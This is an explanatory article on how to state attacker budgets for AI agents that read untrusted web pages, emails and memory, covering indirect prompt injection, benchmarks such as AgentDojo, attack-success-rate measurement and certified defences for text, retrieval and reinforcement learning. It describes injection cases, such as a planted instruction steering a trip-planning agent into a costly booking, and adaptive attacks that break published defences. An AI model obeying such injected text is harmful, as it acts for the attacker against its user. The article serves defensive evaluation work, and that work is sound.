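# Attacker budgets for AI agents that read many untrusted inputs over time

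## What an attacker budget is and why agents make it hard to state

An attacker budget is a stated limit on what an attacker may do to a system that is claimed to be robust within that limit. The idea is old in computer security, and machine learning researchers adopted it when they began to study inputs altered by an adversary to make a model err. For an image classifier, the budget can be a single number. But AI agents read web pages, emails and files for minutes or hours, and strangers may have written any of them, so an attacker's power has several parts that do not combine into one number.

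### What an agent reads

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading what they return. A tool is software, such as a web search, a mail client or a payment service, that the model operates by writing out a request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model reasons about where the task stands, picks a tool and its arguments, receives the result as text, and repeats these steps until the task is finished. An episode is one whole run, from the user's request to the end.

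Everything in an episode goes into one long sequence of text, including the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email. Only special markers show where one stops and the next starts. Nothing in the model's architecture keeps them apart, as Hofer and colleagues point out, so a model trained to follow instructions may follow one it finds in the email.

Untrusted input is anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator may have written. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, files, email, the output of other agents and the agent's own stored memory. This leaves only the operator's instructions and the user's direct message, and users sometimes paste in text from elsewhere.

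An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in an untrusted input to make the agent act for the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the concept and sketched how one could reach the agent, through a page that a search turns up, an email that the attacker sends, or a snippet that the user copies from the attacker's site. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes injections, where the user is the victim, from jailbreaks, where the user works against the intent of the model's designer. A jailbreaker writes the prompt, knows that the model will read it, sees the answer and can try again at once. Someone who plants text on a web page may have none of these advantages, so a budget has to state which ones the attacker has.

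### Why a robustness claim needs a budget

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say every defence paper should state a threat model, which covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could flip bits in the classifier's weights, or alter an image so heavily that it shows something else.

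The standard limit for images is a bound on pixel changes. The attacker alters a photo x to produce x′, and the distance between the two, D(x, x′), must not exceed a small number ε. In a common version, no pixel may change by more than 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Robustness can then be measured as the classifier's error on the worst x′ the bound allows for each photo, averaged over photos. In symbols this is E[max L(f(x′), y)], where f is the classifier, y is the right label, L is the size of the error, and the maximum is over every x′ within ε of x. Testers usually can't compute that maximum exactly, so they approximate it with strong attacks.

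Under a bound of this kind, one altered photo that stays within the limit and fools the system is enough to refute a defence, while an attack that exceeds the limit does not count as a break, even if it is instructive. The bound also makes a certificate possible, which is a proof that no attacker within a stated budget can change a stated outcome. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers do not keep to ε, but argue that a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

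Research on language models dropped this bound early. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) argues that an attacker gains little by making a change invisible, because people do not check a language model's inputs. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that the image bound kept the right answer fixed. Without it, an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to answer "dog". A harmful act by a language model is wrong whatever the input was, so the attacker has no original to stay close to. They conclude that prompt injection attackers are unbounded and that a standard "toy" problem for comparing defences is inherently hard to create. They also note that researchers could impose artificial limits on the text but have mostly chosen to study attackers as they are.

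Both positions concern the wording of the attack. An attacker who is free to write anything can still be limited in other ways. For example, a spammer can put any text into an email but may have no way to write to the recipient's calendar.

### One episode with two poisoned items

Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a week's trip. The agent reads 40 web pages, 15 emails and the user's calendar, and then makes bookings. The attacker controls one of the pages and one of the emails. Each is a poisoned item, meaning a page, document, message or tool result whose content the attacker wrote or altered. Stating the budget as two poisoned items out of 56 sources would leave most of the attacker's power unspecified.

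An attacker budget is incomplete if it doesn't state the number of tries. An attacker whose email fails can send another the next day. Text on a web page about a city can yield thousands of tries without further work, because every assistant that plans a trip there may read it. A limit on tries per victim is therefore quite different from a limit on tries per attacker.

An attacker budget also includes preparation. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts computational effort as a component of an attacker's capability, along with knowledge and constraints on the input. An attacker might write an email in ten minutes, or spend a week testing drafts against a private copy of the same model and send only the best, but the victim receives one email in either case. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no limit on effort because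 they want to know whether a defence can fail at all, and they argue that needing a few days of computing time is a far weaker obstacle than those cryptography provides.

The budget most similar to the pixel bound is a limit on the number of items, which some work on agents uses. *Evo-Attacker* (2026) lets the attacker alter at most B tool results over a whole run. In the trip example, B would be 2. But the same B can describe very different attackers. The attacker in *Evo-Attacker* sees each of the target agent's tool requests and results and chooses when to attack, whereas the trip's attacker wrote both items beforehand and cannot move them.

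A poisoned item also has no effect until the model reads it. This step, delivery, can fail for ordinary reasons, such as when the agent finds a good hotel on the ninth page and never opens the attacker's page. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a test in 20 scenarios that moved the injection later, one turn at a time. With each extra turn, the agent never reached the injected text in roughly three or four more scenarios. In those cases, the model had no injection to resist. Attackers can also make delivery more likely, for instance by raising a page's search ranking, a method Greshake and colleagues already mention.

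How long an item lasts also matters, because an assistant that saves a note from the poisoned page may read it again when it plans the next trip. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by time into four classes: those within one call to the model, those within one session, those that cross sessions through stored memory, and those that sit in the model's weights or training data or have no separate piece of planted text at all. A limit of two items per episode doesn't cover a third item that arrived last month and is still in memory.

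The last part of the budget is knowledge, which Hofer and colleagues split into knowledge of the model and knowledge of the task. An attacker may have the model's weights or only be able to query it, and may know the exact task and files or only the general kind of task. The owner of a travel page knows that trip-planning agents will visit, but probably doesn't know the user's name or what is in their calendar. Tests often give attackers more knowledge than this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers controlled only a fixed part of one data source, but saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. This is fair with respect to knowledge, but the results are less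 informative about attackers who control several items, or about attacks that no participant found.

When an attacker perturbs pixels, a larger ε allows every change that a smaller one allows, so any two claims that use the same distance measure can be compared. Budgets for agents can't always be ordered this way. If one attacker has a thousand tries at one email and another has a single try at ten pages, neither budget includes the other, and a defence could hold against either attacker and fail against the other. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots and other embodied systems, likewise concludes that success rates from different threat models in its field can't be compared directly.

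### How an injection test is built

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model for most later tests, simulates four workplaces: an office suite, a team chat, a bank and a travel agency. Each has made-up data and working tools. A user task is a request, such as booking the cheapest top-rated hotel in London. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as reserving the most expensive hotel in Paris. Placeholders in the data mark where the attacker can write. A scenario combines a user task, an injection task and a place to write, and an attempt is one try by an attacker at one scenario.

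The first version had 629 scenarios, made by pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment: 40 × 6 in the office suite, 21 × 5 in chat, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in banking. Researchers still use this format. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applies it to 13 models.

After each episode, ordinary code inspects the environment to check, for example, whether the agent booked the hotel in London or the one in Paris. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report usefulness and security separately because an agent that refuses every request is secure but useless. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of scenarios where the agent solves the user's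 task without side effects that benefit the attacker. The targeted attack success rate is the share of scenarios where the attacker achieves their goal.

AgentDojo's design makes several assumptions about the attacker's budget without stating them. The tool calls each user task requires are known in advance, so the injection can be placed where the agent will look. The score therefore mostly measures what happens once the agent has read an injected item. The 2024 version set no limit on an injection's length or format, and it did not cover users who give an agent several tasks in a row without clearing its context.

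Evaluators also need to check that the injected text reaches the agent. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited another benchmark whose software placed an injection only if a description field matched one of four fixed phrases. In 39 of 43 scenarios the field matched none of them, so the injected text never reached the agent, but the benchmark still counted the run as an attack. It also recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's own task called for that tool. When Shaw re-scored a set of recorded runs by what the agent had done with the tool, the success rate per run fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

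Another choice is whether the attacks are static or adaptive. A static attack set is a fixed list of injections, usually older than the defence under test. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence or to earlier results. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to accept new attacks because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack and little else. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Narisetty and colleagues say that a static test measures resistance to a known attack set, but people read the result as resistance to attackers. They extend the warning to runtime monitors, which are ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call.

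The two kinds of adaptation use different parts of a budget. An attacker needs to know about a defence to adapt to it, while adapting to earlier results takes repeated tries and some view of what happened. The sender of the trip's poisoned email gets that view only if the agent's response is visible from outside.

### Two attack success rates

"Attack success rate" can refer to two calculations. The rate per attempt divides successes by attempts. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses the rate per scenario. It tries seven attack templates on each of 130 pairs of task and goal, for a total of 910 trials, and counts a pair as broken if any of the seven works. If exactly one template worked on each pair, the rate per scenario would be 100% and the rate per attempt about 14%.

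Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01 and K = 392, that is 98%. The 392 comes from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, in which one method had 392 sampled answers per request and the other had one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

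The formula holds for a single scenario, so applying it to a failure rate averaged across scenarios can mislead. Suppose two agents each fail in 2% of attempts. If the first has a 2% chance of failing in every scenario, 100 independent tries at each scenario will break about 87% of them. If the second always fails in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest, 100 tries still break only 2%. The formula also assumes that tries are independent. An adaptive attacker who learns from unsuccessful attempts can succeed more often than it predicts, while one who repeats the same text to an agent that always gives the same response gains nothing from the extra tries.

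The word "attempt" also needs a definition. Participants in the competition could try an attack in a chat and see the response before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the chats and 12.8% of the submissions. Hofer and colleagues use a different unit. Their rate per scenario allows four attempts, each including a new computer search for an injection followed by six runs against the agent.

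## Guarantees for one prompt with a limited change

A certificate is a proof about every input within the budget, so it covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, whereas an attack success rate describes only the attacks that someone tried. Suppose a tester fools a classifier with a change of size 2, and a certificate rules out every change smaller than 0.6. The smallest change that works is then between 0.6 and 2. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* describes attacks and certificates as upper and lower bounds on robustness. Most practical certification methods may fail to certify an input that no attack can break, so a low certified score is not evidence that attacks exist.

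### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can give any image classifier a certified guarantee against limited changes to the image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the standard guarantee. The method makes many copies of a photo, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the change the attacker may make, so an altered photo produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies as the original, and each answer's share of the vote can change only slightly.

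The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that the classifier puts in the winning class, and pB the share in the runner-up class. No change smaller than R can then alter the result of the vote, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.64 could change one pixel by about 163 of 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 steps each.

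Cohen and colleagues consider every classifier that gives the winning class a share of pA on noisy copies of the original photo, and find the one that gives that class the smallest share on noisy copies of the altered photo. For a change of size δ, that smallest share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − δ/σ). In the example, a change of 0.3 lowers it from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote ties. No classifier with the same pA can do worse, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about the model. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone.

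The guarantee takes a lot of computation, because the shares have to be estimated from samples. For each photo from ImageNet, a large photo collection, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong radius. *RRISE* (2026) puts the GPU time for certifying all 50,000 test images this way at more than 1,500 hours. Noise also reduces accuracy. The best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67% of unaltered photos, and both right and certified on 49%. For a radius of 3, these figures were 44% and 12%.

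### From pixels to words

Noise of this kind can't be added to text, because no word lies 0.3 away from "hotel". Researchers instead hide or delete random tokens (words or pieces of words) and measure the attacker's budget as the number of tokens changed. Some certificates use Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ, so they cover only replacements. Others use edit distance, the smallest number of deletions, insertions and replacements that turns one text into the other. If an attacker adds a sentence, a Hamming certificate no longer applies, but an edit-distance certificate still does if the sentence is short enough. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies text classifiers for edit distance by deleting each token with a fixed probability and voting over the classifier's outputs on the shortened texts. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends this approach with an adaptable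 deletion rate.

Hiding tokens gives a guarantee through a simple counting argument, which Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply to jailbreaks. Suppose the attacker replaces r of a prompt's N tokens, and the classifier sees only k tokens picked at random. The chance that it sees none of the replaced tokens is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

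where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Whenever that happens, the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The attacker can therefore take at most 1 − ρ of the vote from the winning class and give it to the runner-up, so the result stands if pA − pB is greater than 2(1 − ρ). With N = 100 and k = 10, one replaced token requires a margin of 0.2, and five require a margin of 0.83. Seven would require more than 1, which is impossible.

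Showing the model fewer tokens strengthens the guarantee but makes the text harder to understand. Cheng and colleagues' model scored 68.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when they kept 90% of the tokens, and 34.2% when they kept 10%. Their budget lets the attacker change R tokens in the user's part of the prompt but not the surrounding template, and the attacker may know everything about the model. The radii they report are unreliable because the condition in their theorem is weaker than the one they derive in the proof. They report a median certified radius of 8 tokens at their preferred setting, which keeps 70% of the tokens, but a single planted word would then appear in 70% of the samples and could flip the vote by itself.

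### Erasing tokens and checking the rest

A jailbreak often consists of a harmful request followed by a string of tokens that gets the model to comply. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defence for this case called erase-and-check. It runs a safety filter, a model that labels text as harmful or safe, on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d erased tokens. If the filter labels any of these texts harmful, erase-and-check rejects the prompt.

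If the attacker added at most d tokens to the end, one of the remainders is the original request. A filter that flags the original request will therefore flag every version of it within the budget. The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, so it can be calculated without running an attack. Kumar and colleagues report 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the purpose.

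Erase-and-check can certify longer additions than voting because it labels a prompt harmful if even one remainder looks harmful. When Kumar and colleagues adapted smoothing to the same task, a majority of the remainders had to look harmful, so they could certify suffixes of at most half of d.

The same argument works when the attacker can insert tokens elsewhere, but the procedure then has to try every place they could be. The harmful requests in the test set average 16 tokens, so a typical one with 20 tokens added is 36 tokens long. With d = 20, the number of remainders grows as follows, with a 2,000-token web page for comparison:

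| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Remainders of a 36-token prompt | Remainders of a 2,000-token page |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | 530 | 39,810 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 55 billion | about 4 × 10⁴⁷ |

Kumar and colleagues give the growth rates for the number of checks as d, nd and nᵈ for a text of n tokens. With DistilBERT on one GPU, checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds for an inserted block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for six scattered tokens. If the attacker can insert k separate blocks, the number of checks grows as (nd)ᵏ.

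More checks also mean more false alarms, since one mistake is enough to reject a harmless text. With Llama 2 and up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts, but accuracy fell faster when the block could be anywhere. A filter that raised a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would raise about four on the 2,000-token page.

The certificate also does not cover an attacker who makes a safe prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues argue that such an attack makes little sense because users have no reason to get their own prompts rejected. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but a stranger who can write on a hotel's page may well want agents to reject the page.

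### Budgets in recent certificates

Certificates published in 2025 and 2026 mostly keep the small-change budget and extend it to new kinds of model or input. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) study filters that judge a text and an image together, since the two can be harmless separately but harmful as a pair. Their attacker may change d tokens and alter the image within a radius ε. They show that separate certificates for the text and the image do not guarantee the joint decision, because an attacker can stay within both limits and still flip it. The same problem arises when an agent bases one decision on a web page and an email.

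They also certify only that an unsafe input stays flagged, so the threshold for flagging can be below 0.5. If the filter flags anything with a smoothed score above τ, the radius for the image alone becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). In the earlier example, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius from 0.64 to 1.28. But the filter then also flags any harmless input that scores above 0.1.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget to conversations. In its main experiments, the attacker may make five character edits to a reference message at each turn. If the model is guaranteed to stay safe with probability at least 0.95 per turn, the guarantee for the whole conversation is 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.08 after 50. The guarantee falls more slowly if Liu and colleagues assume that a safe conversation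 tends to stay well away from unsafe behaviour, but they estimate this tendency from samples in their experiments. They state that the formal certificate does not cover attacks that work through meaning, such as gradually leading a conversation towards a harmful request.

*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) certifies classification by mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The attacker's budget is a number of replaced tokens. On a standard set of short texts, attacks within the certified limits broke more than 30% of the certificates from older methods. *CertMoE* attributes these failures to the switching between sub-networks. This explanation is doubtful, because Cohen's theorem and the counting argument for hidden tokens require only that the model be a function of its input, and a model that switches sub-networks still is.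 A failure rate this high suggests a problem in how the certificates were calculated or tested.

SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its formal certificate, which assumes that the attacker's added text stops working once k or more of its characters change. This is a different kind of budget, which limits how many character changes the attack can survive but not how long it is. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the assumption rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It substitutes a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k or more characters change. Neither version offers much protection against an instruction in plain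 English, because a model can usually still read it with several typos.

### A page with no clean original

A small-change budget is measured from a text that existed before the attacker changed it. For a jailbreak with added tokens, that text is the bare request. But in the trip-planning example, the attacker wrote every word of the poisoned page, so there is no suitable original to measure a change from.

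If the defender measures the change from an empty page, it is the whole page, perhaps 2,000 tokens, while the certificates above cover a few characters or at most a few dozen tokens. The defender cannot measure from the page that an honest author would have written, because nobody has that page. If the defender measures from the page the agent received, a certificate would prove that the agent responds the same way to every page that differs by a few tokens. But if the received page has already hijacked the agent, this only proves that those slightly different pages would hijack it too. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences for language models while attacks remain so hard to bound.

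Some pages have a clean original. If a hotel's page includes guest reviews and the attacker wrote one of them, the original is the page without that review. An insertion budget makes sense for such a page, but it has to be large. The harmful requests in Kumar's test set show that a complete instruction can fit into 16 tokens, and a review can easily be 200 tokens long.

Under the counting argument for hidden tokens, budgets of this size would sharply limit how much of a page each sample can include. Without further knowledge of the model, a vote is safe only if more than half of the samples contain none of the attacker's tokens. If the attacker wrote 16 of a page's 2,000 tokens, each sample can include at most 84 tokens, about 4% of the page. If the attacker wrote 200, each sample can include at most six, which is too little of a hotel's page for an agent to plan a trip.

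Erase-and-check is also poorly suited to injections, because its guarantee depends on finding a harmful request underneath harmless-looking additions, while an injection is a harmful addition to a page that may otherwise be harmless. To isolate a 30-token instruction on a 2,000-token page, the procedure would have to erase the other 1,970 tokens. The filter would then have to recognise the instruction as harmful, but an instruction to forward a booking confirmation, for example, is harmful only if the user did not want it.

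The outcome to guarantee is also hard to define. Most certificates for text prove that a label stays the same, as Wang and colleagues note, but an agent's actions should change with what it reads. If a hotel raises its price, the agent may be right to book another one. A proof that no small edit can change the booking would rule out this correct response along with the attacks.

Testing against a small attacker budget can expose a weak defence, as the pixel bound does for images, but a filter that withstands five changed characters may still fail against a whole page of text written by an attacker. Some certificates for agents therefore count larger units and let the attacker write anything within them. *SMSR* (2026), for example, counts poisoned entries in an agent's memory. Other proofs rely on restricting what the agent's tools may do.

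## Guarantees for a limited number of poisoned documents or steps

The proof behind a certificate for a limited number of poisoned documents relies on the documents the attacker doesn't control, so it doesn't need clean originals of the poisoned ones. Researchers have certified question-answering systems this way since 2024. Older proofs from reinforcement learning cover a related limit on how much an attacker may interfere over many steps.

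### One vote for each document

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component searches a collection of texts for the k passages that best match a question, and a language model reads them and writes an answer. If the model reads all the passages in one prompt, a single poisoned passage can determine the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each passage separately and software then combines the answers. An attacker who controls k′ of the passages can therefore change only k′ of the separate answers.

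For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a plain majority vote. Suppose seven of ten passages lead to one answer and three to another. If the attacker alters one of the seven votes, the first answer still wins 6 to 4, but altering two ties the vote at 5 to 5. A lead of L votes survives r altered votes only if L is greater than 2r, so even a unanimous vote of ten survives at most four.

Xiang and colleagues mostly consider an attacker who adds passages instead of rewriting existing ones. The k′ new passages push the k′ lowest-ranked honest passages off the list. The certificate counts the votes of the honest passages that are sure to stay, and it holds if the leading answer is ahead by more than k′ votes. In the example, two added passages can force a tie if the two they displace had voted for the leader. If those two had voted for the runner-up, the leader would be ahead by 7 to 1 among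 the remaining honest passages, and the certificate would hold. The attacker may place the new passages at any rank, and may know the question, the model's weights and every detail of the defence.

Open questions are harder because "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer in different words, so one version of RobustRAG counts keywords. It extracts keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that occur in at least a threshold number of answers, and asks the model to answer again from these keywords alone. To certify a question, the software sorts the keywords from the unpoisoned documents' answers into those that will pass the threshold whatever the attacker does, those that can't pass it even with the attacker's help, and those in between. It then runs the model on every possible selection from the in-between group and records the worst result.

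This argument works only if the threshold is higher than k′. Otherwise, the attacker's words can pass it without support from honest passages. In the experiments with short answers, the threshold was three answers or a fifth of all the answers given, whichever was lower. If only four honest passages and one poisoned passage yield answers, the threshold falls to one. Xiang and colleagues' published certification procedure does not check for this case, so some certified results for the keyword version may be too high.

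Another version combines the answers token by token. The model computes the probability of each possible next token from each passage separately, and the software adds each token's probabilities across passages. A poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so for short answers a token that leads by more than k′ is safe.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B, on ten passages per question from Google Search. The ranges below cover both models and the different ways of combining answers:

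| Test set | Correct without an attack | Certified against one poisoned passage | Correct under two tested attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% | not reported |
| RealtimeQA, open answers | 61–71% | 31–38% | 56–72% |
| Natural Questions, open answers | 53–62% | 26–36% | 51–65% |

A certified accuracy of 71% means that for 71 of the 100 questions in the set, no text in a single added passage can make the answer wrong. Of the other 29, the model got 19 wrong without any attack, and the proof failed for the remaining ten, which may still be safe. The gap between certified and measured accuracy is larger for open answers. With Mistral-7B and keywords, RobustRAG was certified on 38% of the RealtimeQA questions and answered 72% correctly under attack, so its accuracy against the strongest possible attacker lies between these figures. With 100 questions per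 set, each percentage has a sampling error of up to about ten points.

The scoring is lenient for a security test. A response counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, whatever else it contains.

The guarantee weakens as the attacker gains passages, and reaches zero when they control five of the ten. Xiang and colleagues argue that no defence could do better from the passages alone, because even a person could not tell which half to believe. They consider a small k′ realistic for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results, but this depends on the query. A search for a small guesthouse, for example, may return several pages that its owner wrote.

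### Voting over combinations of documents

RobustRAG reads each passage alone by default, so it can miss an answer that requires combining two of them. It can instead read passages in groups, but then there are fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of up to three make four groups, so two poisoned passages in different groups are enough to tie the vote.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible group of n passages from the K that the search returns. It turns each group into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the smallest region that contains more than half of these embeddings and picks the group at its centre. The language model receives a weighted average of that group's embeddings instead of the original texts.

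The method needs more than half of the groups to be free of poisoned passages:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where ε is the number of poisoned passages. In the main experiments, K was 8 and n was 3, which makes 56 groups. With one poisoned passage, 35 groups are clean and the condition holds. With two, only 20 are clean and it fails. Eight separate votes could survive three altered ones if they were unanimous, so reading passages in threes costs a good deal of robustness. Tan and colleagues report tests with 20% of the passages poisoned, which is 1.6 out of eight. If they rounded this up to two, the certificate did not cover those tests.

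The certificate also proves less than RobustRAG's. It limits the angle by which an attacker can shift the combined embedding, but it does not prove that the answer stays correct. For Mistral-7B, the guaranteed limits under attack ranged from 69 to 89 degrees. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have no similarity on this measure, so these limits rule out very little.

PRA-RAG's practical results are better than its guarantee. Tan and colleagues report attack success rates as low as 1%, but they measured these against four known poisoning attacks, and the defence is not primarily meant for prompt injection. In their comparison on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG had an attack success rate of 1%, an accuracy of 62% and a response time of about 6 seconds, compared with 9%, 66% and 27 seconds for RobustRAG. In RobustRAG's original evaluation, the delay was much smaller, at most 3.7 times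 that of an undefended system.

Later filters still assume that most passages are honest. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes passages whose representation inside a second model differs from the rest. Its guarantee requires an honest majority and an attacker with no access to that second model, whereas RobustRAG's certificate holds even if the attacker knows everything. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) works at the search stage and gives conditions on the number of poisoned fragments under which no poisoned document reaches the top results. That would help keep k′ small, but the proof relies on a simplifying assumption about how the poisoned fragments are spread.

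### Budgets per step and per episode

All these systems answer a question once. Certificates for long sequences of decisions exist in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect rewards. They cover programs that play simple video games or balance a pole on a cart, not language models. The attacker distorts what the program observes at each step.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the attacker one budget B for the whole episode. If εₜ is the distortion at step t, the limit is

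√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B

The attacker may spend the budget on one frame of the game or spread it over hundreds, and may decide at each step after seeing everything that has happened so far. The defence adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. Suppose the program achieves some outcome, such as winning, with probability p when nobody attacks. Under attack, the probability is still at least

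Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Cohen and colleagues derived the same expression for a single photo, so with σ = 0.5 and a total attack budget of 0.3, a program that wins 90% of its noisy games will again win at least 75% under attack.

The result is surprising because an adaptive attacker seems to have an advantage. The noise at one step affects the program's move, which affects the next observation, and the attacker can respond to all three. Cohen's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the attacker's change does not depend on the noise. Kumar, Levine and Feizi first show that an attacker gains nothing from acting at random. They then take the last two steps at which the attacker interferes and show that, in the worst case, using the same budget on the earlier step alone does as much damage. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to the first step, where the attacker has nothing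 to adapt to and the ordinary formula applies.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, instead limit the distortion at every step to ε. This attacker never runs out of budget, so their power grows with the length of the episode. Over H steps, the total distortion can reach ε√H. For the same program as above and a limit of 0.1 per step, the guarantee falls as follows:

| Steps in the episode | Largest total distortion | Guaranteed win rate |
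|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 86% |
| 9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 24% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.3% |

With a fixed budget of 0.3 for the episode, the guarantee would be 75% at any length, provided the program still won 90% of its noisy games. But a fixed budget becomes less realistic as episodes get longer, and the certificate can become useless for another reason. In the video game Pong, Kumar, Levine and Feizi obtained a useful guarantee for a single goal, which takes around 100 steps, but not for a full game, which ends when one side has 21 goals. Their proof allows for one distorted frame ruining everything that follows, whereas in Pong each goal is nearly independent of the ones before it. An attacker therefore needs a larger budget to lower the average score over a full game, but the program can't tolerate correspondingly more noise.

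CROP can also certify individual moves. For each step, it computes how large a distortion the program can withstand without changing its move. If ε is below the smallest of these values, no move changes, and in a game without randomness the whole episode is identical to the one without an attack. If ε is larger, CROP follows every move it cannot rule out and reports the lowest final score. Wu and colleagues found that this bound often matched the result of a real attack exactly. However, the number of possible episodes can grow quickly, reaching about a million with two possible moves at each of 20 steps.

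These values vary a great deal within an episode. In Pong, they rose and fell regularly as the ball moved back and forth. An attacker with a budget for the whole episode can save it for the vulnerable moments, as the attacker in Kumar, Levine and Feizi's tests did.

The same difference arises when the budget is a number of documents. Suppose an agent makes 20 searches and reads ten passages each time. A limit of one poisoned passage per search allows 20 in total but never two in the same search, whereas a limit of three per episode allows all three to appear in one search, where they would turn a vote of 7 to 3 into 4 to 6. So a claim that an agent withstands "three poisoned passages" is incomplete unless it includes the period over which they are counted.

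A limit on the number of poisoned passages in an episode also does little to help a step-by-step proof. Even if the attacker can poison only one passage, they can choose which search it appears in, so every search needs a certificate against one poisoned passage. If 71% of searches had such a certificate, independently of one another, all five searches in a chain would be certified only 18% of the time. Kumar, Levine and Feizi avoid this problem by certifying the final outcome and letting individual moves change.

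### A statistical bound for tool selection

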